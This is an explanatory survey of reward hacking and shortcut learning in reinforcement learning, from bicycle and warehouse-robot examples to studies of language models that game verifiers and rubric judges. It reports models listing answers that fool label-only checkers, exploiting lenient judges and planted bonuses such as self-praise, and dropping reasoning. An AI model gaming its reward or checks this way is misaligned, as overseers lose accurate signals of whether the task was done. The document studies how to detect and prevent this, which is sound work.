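# Testing whether reinforcement learning policies earn shaped rewards through shortcuts

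## What shaped rewards and shortcuts are, and how a test works

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a language model, by scoring what it does. After the agent acts, its surroundings or a checking program return a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Sometimes the agent scores higher by relying on a surface feature of its training setting, such as the position of the correct answer in a list or the colour of an object it is supposed to find. The improvement then disappears when that feature is removed. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and with a badly designed test they can mistake it for ordinary failure or miss it altogether.

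### Policies, rewards and returns

The rule by which an agent chooses its actions is its policy, usually a neural network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, writes the policy as a function π that takes the agent's internal state and gives an action. For a language model, the policy is the model and its actions are the text it produces. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over a whole run. Most formulations also discount rewards that come late, so that the return from a given moment is

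G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward on the eleventh step counts for about 35% of its face value. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting: the sum stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded, and the formula fits the ordinary preference for getting things sooner.

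A reward that matches the task exactly is often too rare to learn from. Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch goods from the shelf named on an order. One point per correct item would describe the job well, but an untrained robot could roam for days without earning a point. Its engineers therefore add a small reward for every metre the robot moves closer to the right shelf. This is a shaped reward, which is a training reward that uses added terms or a convenient substitute to guide learning towards a task that is hard to reward directly. Some added terms, known as potential-based shaping, provably leave the best policy unchanged, but most have no such guarantee.

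*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses R̄ for the true reward and R̂ for the designed one. If J(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under reward R, training increases J(π, R̂), but the engineers care about J(π, R̄). They can seldom compute R̄ outside small simulations, so they use an intended measure instead, which is the best available measure of whether the task was actually done. For the robot, that could be the number of correct items on the packing table.

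### Verifiers, RLVR and GRPO

For language models, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks an output and returns a score. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which the verifier's score is the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers into three groups. Answer checkers compare a final answer with a reference, execution-based checkers run a program against tests, and model-based verifiers use a language model as judge. All three make mistakes, including false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong output. For example, the survey mentions language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

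Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples several outputs to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and the verifier accepts four. The average reward is 0.25, each accepted answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58, and the update makes answers like the accepted ones more probable. If the verifier accepts all 16 or none, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO has no measure of quality besides the verifier's reward, so, as Gupta and Joshi point out, it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

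A well-known case of RLVR also includes a shaped reward for text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a model with GRPO on 16 outputs per question and added two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The tags make an output easier to read and process but have no bearing on whether the answer is right. On a 2024 set of competition mathematics problems, the share of correct first answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

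Any such gain is relative to the base model, which here means the model before the reinforcement learning under study. Many papers use the term only for a model that has had just its initial training on text. That DeepSeek run started from such a model, but other experiments start from one that has already been through instruction tuning and even an earlier round of reinforcement learning. This difference matters when judging whether a habit is new.

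### Artifacts and shortcuts

The standard account of shortcuts comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort images or texts into categories. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the shapes in the same positions, but no better than chance when the shapes were moved.

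At least three rules fit those training pictures. A network could classify them by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People assume shape is the intended rule, but nothing in the pictures favours it. The network learned to classify by location. A convolutional network could not have learned that rule, because its design makes absolute position hard to use. Which rule is learned therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

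Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Some rules work on the training data, some of those also work on new data from the same source, and only some of those still work when the data changes systematically. Shortcuts are the rules that work on new data from the same source but fail after the change. A held-out test from the same source as the training data therefore cannot expose a shortcut, however large the test is. A rising reward curve is even weaker evidence, because it usually comes from the training cases themselves.

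For policies, it helps to distinguish artifacts from shortcuts, which the classifier literature often covers with one word. An artifact is a surface feature of the task, the environment or the checker that correlates with reward in training but is not part of the task. A shortcut is a policy's reliance on an artifact instead of doing the task. A setting can contain many artifacts that a given policy ignores.

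*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the same distinction for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Let T be the instructed task, U the visual information needed for it, Z an irrelevant visual cue and A the action. In training, T and Z are statistically dependent. The intended policy chooses A from U and T. The shortcut policy uses Z instead of T and hardly responds when the instruction changes.

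### The two-by-two table

In the warehouse example, suppose there are four numbered shelves, and the order gives the number of the right one. During training, the staff stick a yellow label on whichever shelf holds the ordered goods so they can check the runs at a glance. The robot's camera sees the label too. After training, the robot drives to the right shelf every time, and nobody can tell from its record whether it matches the numbers or follows the yellow label.

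| | Yellow label | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Right shelf | Occurs in training | Never occurs in training |
| Wrong shelf | Never occurs in training | Occurs in training |

Training produces runs only in the two cells where label and task agree, so more training of the same kind can't show whether the policy uses a shortcut. A test has to produce runs in the cells where they disagree.

A neutralised test removes the artifact and leaves the task unchanged. In the shelf example, this means taking the labels off every shelf, which fills the cell for a right shelf with no label. A crossed test keeps the artifact but makes it point to the wrong action. Moving the label to one of the wrong shelves does this and fills both empty cells. In both tests, the order still specifies a single correct shelf, because otherwise a drop in the score wouldn't show that the policy had relied on the label.

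Four imaginary robots show what the tests can tell apart. The figures are the share of runs that end at the right shelf.

| How the robot chooses | Training | Neutralised test | Crossed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the label, guesses if there is none | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Follows the label, matches the number if there is none | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% |

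The robot in the third row shows why both tests are needed. It does the job correctly when the labels are removed, so it would pass if the neutralised test were the only one. But it drives to the wrong shelf whenever a label points to it.

Researchers have already used both kinds of test on classifiers. Geirhos and colleagues list a dataset of written arguments from which researchers had removed known giveaway words, and pictures in which cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Standard image classifiers relied on the texture and labeled the cat an elephant.

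A crossed test also distinguishes a shortcut from incompetence, provided the tester records where the robot goes when it fails. A robot that cannot read numbers and ignores labels ends up at all the wrong shelves about equally often, whereas one that follows labels ends up at the yellow one. Gerigk and colleagues counted these two kinds of failure separately in a simulated task. The instruction was to put a cube on the left or right mat, and during training the background was always brown for left and white for right. Two closely related models, SmolVLA and a variant with a different vision-language component, learned from the same demonstrations and succeeded in 98% and 90% of cases on the familiar pairings. With the backgrounds swapped, success fell to 5% and 0%. The variant chose the side that matched the background in all its crossed runs, while SmolVLA never did, so SmolVLA's failures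 had some other cause. Both models learned by imitation and not from reward, so the experiment is evidence about how to measure a shortcut but weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Spurious Tool Use*, on a policy that did learn from reward. They used GRPO to train a language model that could call a web search or run Python code, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In one run, every factual question carried a line that imitated a web-index source tag, and no mathematics problem did. They then added the line to mathematics problems, where a search is useless. On a set of school-level problems, the model searched in 40.1% of cases with the line and 0.9% without it. A control model, trained on the same questions without the line, searched in 1.5% of cases with it and 0.1% without it. A model might react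 to such a line anyway, so the control is needed to link the behaviour to the pairing of the line with factual questions in training. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Accuracy on those problems was 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it. The model mostly made its pointless search and then answered correctly. Defining shortcuts as rules that fail under changed conditions would barely cover this case, so it is better to define them by reliance on the artifact than by a wrong final answer.

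### Three senses of transfer

People say that a gain "fails to transfer" when they mean quite different things.

One sign of a shortcut is that the same outputs do worse under a stricter measure. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains and asked for a general rule, for instance that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and a verifier that checked only the resulting labels accepted the list. The researchers then checked the same output against a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name. Only a real rule still gives the right labels after the renaming.

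Transfer can also mean doing the same task without the artifact. The neutralised and crossed tests measure this by having the policy act again under changed conditions.

Generalization in the broadest sense is transfer to new tasks. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning on questions from two mathematics collections also raised scores on benchmarks outside them. Failure at a new task is poor evidence of a shortcut, though, because a robot that matches shelf numbers perfectly may still be unable to get around a building with stairs.

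A robot can also fit either of the first two senses without fitting the other. An inspector who rechecks the label-follower's training runs will find every item correct, because the yellow shelf was always the right one. Only moving or removing the label will reveal what the robot is following. A different robot might ignore labels, drive to the right shelf and stay there, collecting its reward for nearness without picking anything up. Removing the labels wouldn't change that robot's behavior, but counting the items on the packing table would show that it had delivered none.

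Either comparison measures the lost gain, the part of a training gain that disappears when the artifact is removed or the checker is made stricter. Suppose the robot reached the right shelf in 25% of runs before training, with or without labels, and after training reaches it in 95% of runs with labels and 40% without. The gain is 70 points with labels and 15 without, so the lost gain is 55 points. Gupta and Joshi cite a real case in which a policy trained with GRPO against a model that scores individual reasoning steps lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were reworded.

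### Three explanations

Three explanations compete to account for lost gains:

- The reward pays for the wrong thing: the shaped reward or the verifier gives credit to behaviour that does not do the task, and training delivers that behaviour, as with the robot that hovers.
- The training cases fit more than one policy: every reward was deserved, but artifact and task always agreed, so following the label earned as much as matching the number (when the policy stays capable but pursues the wrong target, the literature speaks of goal misgeneralization).
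- Training selects errors the model already made: the base model produced the faulty behaviour some of the time, and reinforcement learning raised its share.

The faulty-reward and ambiguous-cases explanations differ on two questions of fact. The first is whether any behaviour in training earned reward without doing the task, which only the faulty-reward explanation requires. The second is whether the behaviour existed before training began. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes a split on this question in the RLVR literature. Some researchers hold that exploitation of the verifier is inherited from the base model, while others hold that reinforcement learning amplifies it. The paper notes that the two camps' experiments differ too much in design to show what decides the outcome. In practice, the right fix depends on the explanation. A stricter verifier won't help if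 the robot earned every reward by doing the task, and training in a warehouse with shuffled labels won't help if the robot is rewarded for hovering.

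## First explanation: the reward pays for the wrong thing

The most direct explanation for a lost gain is that the shaped reward R̂ favours the wrong behaviour. Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest under R̂. If that differs from what does best under the true reward R̄, a stronger algorithm or a longer run only moves the policy further from the intended behaviour.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

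In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for moving closer to the goal, and it learned to ride in circles. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the agent could keep collecting this reward indefinitely without reaching the goal.

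A bicycle riding in a circle that is not centred on the goal gets closer to the goal for part of each lap and further away for the rest. If the reward function gives a bonus for approaching and no penalty for retreating, every lap adds to the total reward.

An invented example shows how much more reward circling can earn than riding to the goal. Suppose the bicycle starts 100 m from the goal and covers 10 m per step. It earns 0.1 for each step that brings it 10 m closer, nothing for a step away, and 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the run. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a straight ride takes ten steps and returns about 1.87, of which 0.96 comes from approach bonuses and 0.91 from reaching the goal. If the bicycle instead rides laps from 100 m to 90, 80, 90 and back to 100, it earns two bonuses per lap and the run never ends, so the return adds up to about 5.05. Circling therefore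 returns more than riding straight to the goal unless the reward for reaching the goal is more than about 4.5.

Marklund and colleagues describe the same pattern in a boat-racing game. The agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to drive in circles through the same few targets without finishing a lap.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this problem. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the term

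F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. A step to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and a step back costs about as much.

The proof that this is safe takes one sum. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted total of the added terms is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁))

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses to

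γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless run, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as long as Φ stays bounded, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). This term depends on where the agent started, not on what it did, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change their ranking.

For the bicycle, let Φ be −0.01 times its distance from the goal in metres, so that Φ is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. Without discounting, a lap earns +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, a total of zero. With γ at 0.99, each lap earns a small amount, but the discounted shaping rewards from endless laps total exactly 1, the same as for every other policy. The table gives the full returns, including the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

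| Policy | With the approach bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Rides straight to the goal | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| Rides laps forever | 5.05 | 1.00 |
| Stands still at the start | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the added reward is not a difference of potentials, a worse policy may earn the most reward, and the designer cannot rule this out without knowing more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to added rewards that were not differences of potentials, and showed how to build potentials from distances and subgoals.

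### Where the guarantee stops

Real training runs have a time limit, so the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish. It rewards the policy for being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

Suppose the warehouse robot from the previous section starts at the packing table, where Φ is 0. Φ is 2 at the shelf, a delivery to the table earns 1, and there is no discounting. A robot that drives to the shelf and waits there ends with a shaping total of 2. A robot that fetches the goods ends back at the table, with a shaping total of 0 and a delivery reward of 1. Waiting therefore earns more, even though every shaping term is a difference of potentials. Setting the potential to zero wherever the run ends fixes this. The waiting robot then gets a shaping term of −2 on its last step, which reduces its total to 0, while the robot that delivers the goods still earns 1.

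This limit matters for language models because an output is a short run and the reward usually arrives once, when the text is complete. A bonus for putting the reasoning between tags, like the one in DeepSeek-R1, depends only on the finished output, so it is a leftover term, and setting the final potential to zero would remove it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover format bonuses or most other terms that developers add to a verifier's score.

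The guarantee also holds only relative to the original reward. If that reward favors the wrong behavior, potential-based shaping helps the agent find that behavior sooner. The guarantee is also about the best policy, which a real run may never reach. Two shaping terms with the same best policy can still produce quite different policies if training stops before reaching it.

### When the surroundings change

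A shaped reward that is harmless in the environment it was designed for can be harmful in others. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) analysed this problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. Many rewards explain the same demonstrations equally well, including every potential-shaped version of the right one, so the method may return a reward that includes shaping.

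A problem arises if that reward is a fixed table with one entry for each state and action. Each entry includes the potential of the state the action led to when the table was made. When the dynamics (the rules that determine which state follows an action) change, the table becomes outdated.

Suppose the robot stands at a junction two steps from the shelf, and Φ is minus the number of steps remaining. Turning left leads through a door to a spot one step from the shelf, so the table entry for "left at the junction" is −1 − (−2) = +1. This does no harm until the staff lock the door, leaving only a longer route on the right. A robot that turns left then bumps into the door and stays where it is. A freshly computed shaping term would be −2 − (−2) = 0, but the robot still receives +1 from the table for each attempt.

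Suppose we train a new robot in the altered building on the old table, with 50 steps per run and the goods worth 10. The robot earns 12 by going the long way round, of which 2 is shaping, and 50 by pushing at the locked door.

This failure involves no artifact, such as a label on the shelves, that a neutralised test could remove. The best policy under the reward was also the right one in the building the engineers made it for. They could have avoided the problem by keeping the shaping as a formula and having the training program recompute it from the states the robot actually visits, because the collapsing-sum argument holds under any dynamics.

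Fu and colleagues addressed this by learning a reward that depends only on the state and using a separate term to absorb the shaping. They tested it in a maze whose wall moved after the reward was learned and on a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs. In both changed settings, new policies trained on the state-only reward performed far better than those trained on a reward that also depended on the action.

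### How often can a proxy mislead?

The examples so far could be unlucky designs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a substitute reward, or proxy, is safe to optimise at all. By their definition, R̂ and R̄ are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J(π, R̂) < J(π′, R̂) and J(π, R̄) > J(π′, R̄)

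In words, switching from π to π′ raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom ignores the kitchen, yet it is unhackable: no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A small change in the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone, worth 3.

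These robots either clean a room or don't. When policies can choose at random, they can do anything slightly more or less often, and very few proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return.

A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each state-action pair multiplied by how often the policy visits it. The return is therefore a linear function of the visit frequencies. Unless the returns under two reward functions increase in the same direction, some change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Potential-based shaping avoids this conflict because it adds the same constant to every policy's return, which doesn't change the direction in which the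 return increases.

This makes the first explanation available for practically any imperfect reward. If nearly every proxy is hackable, an engineer who knows that a particular one is hackable still can't tell whether training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" because it counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true score as a problem, although training is unlikely to find one. They also note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, citing an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built faulty proxies on purpose and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

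A later definition is closer to what an engineer can measure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy reaches. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the test for hacking as whether the policy that is best under the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. A small disagreement between the proxy and the true reward doesn't count as hacking on its own.

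### Means treated as ends

Engineers and human raters often reward a useful intermediate step as if it were the goal. Marklund and colleagues studied how much damage a slight confusion of this kind can do. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can move to an intermediate state with reward −1 and then to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state.

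Suppose M is 100 and the agent leaves the common state about once in 100 steps. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or just under 1 per step. Now suppose a designer gives a reward of 5 for the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Completing rounds now earns about 1 per step, while sitting in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst that any policy can get.

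Their theorem generalises this to any learned reward that mixes the true reward with the value of a state, meaning the reward a good policy can expect to collect from that state onward. However small the share of value, a large enough M and a slow enough exit from the common state make the policy that earns the most learned reward the worst one.

This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, even though value is a valid potential. Potential-based shaping uses the difference in value between one state and the next, so an agent gains no advantage by staying put. The confused reward uses the value of the current state at every step, so an agent can collect it by standing still.

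Marklund and colleagues cite a real case from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can earn the reward for completing it only once. The learned reward was high on the ladder's top rung because success was near, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely.

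Such rewards arise easily. People who compare two short clips tend to prefer the one they expect to lead to a better future, but a common learning method treats that preference as evidence of reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps in this way, the method recovers the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified model of human choice, and they expect the condition in their main theorem to be too restrictive for real settings. The ladder therefore illustrates the mechanism more than it tests it.

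### What the policy finds first

A reward function can also fail by giving the same reward for the right behaviour and for an easier wrong one. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an environment with this flaw. A simulated robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, where four contain dirt and one is a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The sensor that supplies the reward counts cells that don't look dirty, but the intended measure is the number of loads of dirt that reach the bin.

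Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and ended with a sensor score of 24 and no deliveries. The other delivered the dirt and ended with an average sensor score of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. The sensor scores were nearly the same, but covering dirt takes a single action, while a delivery takes a long chain of correct ones. An agent trained on the sensor reward for 500 runs learned to cover two of the four patches and delivered nothing.

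Osei gives that agent's final sensor score as 23, although the 20 cells that started clean plus two covered patches make 22. The number of deliveries is zero either way. The agent also had potential-based shaping to guide it towards the dirt and the bin. This shaping worked as intended but did not correct the fault in the sensor reward.

Because Osei designed the gap, the total improvement in the sensor score provably equals the number of deliveries plus the number of patches the agent covered or picked up and never delivered. A second agent received a penalty for covering or abandoning dirt. It covered none, delivered two loads and was still carrying a third when time ran out. It also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not be the only reason for this result.

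Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, looked at the same preference for easy reward in language models. They defined three formats, each containing the one before it. The easiest required a box around the final answer, the next also required answer tags around the response, and the hardest required a separate block of reasoning as well. All three earned the same reward, so an output in the hardest format collected all of it at once. With three training algorithms and two models, the box reward rose first and levelled off within 200 to 300 steps, the answer tags followed, and the reasoning block came last. (The introduction to the paper has the hardest format never learned at all, which the authors' own learning curves contradict.)

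Part of this order follows from the design. Every output in the hardest format also has a boxed answer, so the box can never be rarer than the reasoning block. A second version of the experiment avoided this by making the formats mutually exclusive. All formats still earned the same reward, and every run settled on the easiest. In a third version, the hardest format earned four times as much as the easiest. The box still came first, but the two harder formats then rose together, so the size of the reward mattered.

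Sanyal and colleagues also trained six models with a reward that could be earned either by reasoning and then answering or by answering alone. All six dropped the reasoning. On a set of school-level word problems, the largest model's accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 94.6% when the reward required reasoning. Only the smallest model was more accurate without reasoning, and the difference was slight.

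This result fits poorly with the strict form of the first explanation. According to the paper, the models gave up reward for correct answers to secure the reward for format. But reasoning also qualified for the format reward, so a policy that reasoned, as intended, would have earned more in total, and training still did not find that policy. An engineer therefore has to ask both whether the reward ranks the intended behaviour highest and whether training can find it as easily as the alternatives.

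The same question comes up with models that repair software. If a model earns partial credit for opening files, editing code and running tests, it can collect that credit on every bug without fixing one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a manual based on runs with one or a few graphics processors, reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It also lists a flat solve rate with a nonzero reward among the symptoms that call for a diagnosis. Rewarding activity would produce that symptom, but so would a task beyond the model's ability, and Verma first checks whether the task is within reach. When a model has gamed a combined reward, Verma advises making the reward depend on correctness.

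### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

The largest experiments on this explanation concern open-ended answers, such as medical advice, which a program can't check against a single correct result. Developers often score these answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one question. A language model acts as judge and marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. The judge may credit a criterion the answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

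Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two faults separately. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different developers then marked the answers against the same rubrics. The answers and rubrics were the same, so any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's had to come from the judging.

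Before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8% of its verdicts on science criteria were false positives, compared with about 5% in both fields for GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what they call the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Field and training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
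|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Part of the rise in the exploitation rate may come from how the rate is calculated, because mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements run out. But results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, suggest that the harm was real. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end.

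The judges' mistaken credits fell into three groups of similar size: passing answers that met only part of a compound criterion, crediting points that an answer merely implied, and accepting a related point in place of the required one. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many.

#### The self-internalization gap

Consulting three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is

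Δ = average of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric)

where ℓ is the mean log-probability per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If ℓ is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy writes, unprompted, much as it would if it could read the rubric.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). The two peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end. A developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training. But the measure uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't detect a bad rubric.

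#### Faults in the rubric

A better judge did not solve that problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the base model. The panel chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but chose the base model's on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness and lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

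The rubrics' weighting may explain why. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong, padded or misleading. Over training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also grew longer and included more incorrect claims.

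By the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, a policy that ends up worse than its base model is a clear case of hacking. Here, though, language models judged overall quality, and there was only one training run per setting. The link to the balance of the rubrics is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the model on rubrics that gave errors more weight.

#### A planted fault

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to a controlled test by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge checked for a single irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. This feature was either a set of favoured words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a particular layout. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter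 model with each of the four features on each of two datasets, for a total of eight settings.

In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score stalled or fell. The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training, because the model then learned it along with better work. In the other two settings, the model never exploited the feature, even though doing so would have earned just as much reward. A faulty reward was thus not enough to cause exploitation within these runs, which fits Skalse and colleagues' warning that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

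On HealthBench, a separate benchmark, the model's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training on medical questions without a planted feature. When self-praise earned the bonus, the score fell to 36.1.

### What the training cases should reveal

If the reward favors the wrong behavior, the gap between the reward and the intended measure should already be visible on the training cases. An engineer can check by using the intended measure to rescore the outputs that earned the reward, without a new warehouse or a relabelled shelf.

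Several of these experiments support this. Osei's agent failed on the only layout it had trained on. Wang and colleagues compared the two scores on the outputs the model produced during training. Mahmoud and colleagues used held-out questions from the same collections, which is slightly less direct. Helff and colleagues also applied a stricter measure to an unchanged output, using the renamed train puzzles described in the previous section.

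The prediction depends on having an intended measure that doesn't miss the same failures as the reward. If one kind of answer can fool both, agreement between their scores is weak evidence of quality. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with judges that reason before they give a score. The policy learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge meant to represent true quality, and it reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

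The locked door is a different kind of exception. Shaping designed for the old dynamics makes the right policy optimal in the original building and misleads only after the building changes, so rescoring the original runs would not reveal the problem. The training cases can also agree fully with the intended measure when the reward is correct but a cue, such as the yellow label, always accompanies the right shelf.

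## Second explanation: the training cases fit more than one policy

The second explanation attributes lost gains to the training cases. The yellow label always marks the ordered goods during training, so the robot that follows the label fetches the right goods every time, and even a perfect measure of the task would give it a full score.

### Equal behaviour earns equal return

Take two policies π and π′ that choose the same actions in every state that comes up during training, and may differ anywhere else. Both start from the same states and take the same first action, so they reach any given second state with the same probability. The same holds at every later step. Each possible run τ is therefore equally probable under both policies, and

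J(π, R) = Σ P(τ | π) G(τ) = Σ P(τ | π′) G(τ) = J(π′, R)

where the sums go over all runs and G(τ) is the return of run τ under the reward R.

This argument holds for any reward R, including the true reward R̄ and the shaped reward R̂. Separating these two policies therefore requires new training cases, and improving the reward, the natural remedy under the first explanation, cannot do it.

In practice, two policies seldom earn exactly the same reward in training, and the shortcut often earns more. Suppose the robot that reads the order misreads one number in ten. It earns 0.9 per run on average, while the robot that follows the label earns 1. Each reward is still correct, but training now favours following the label.

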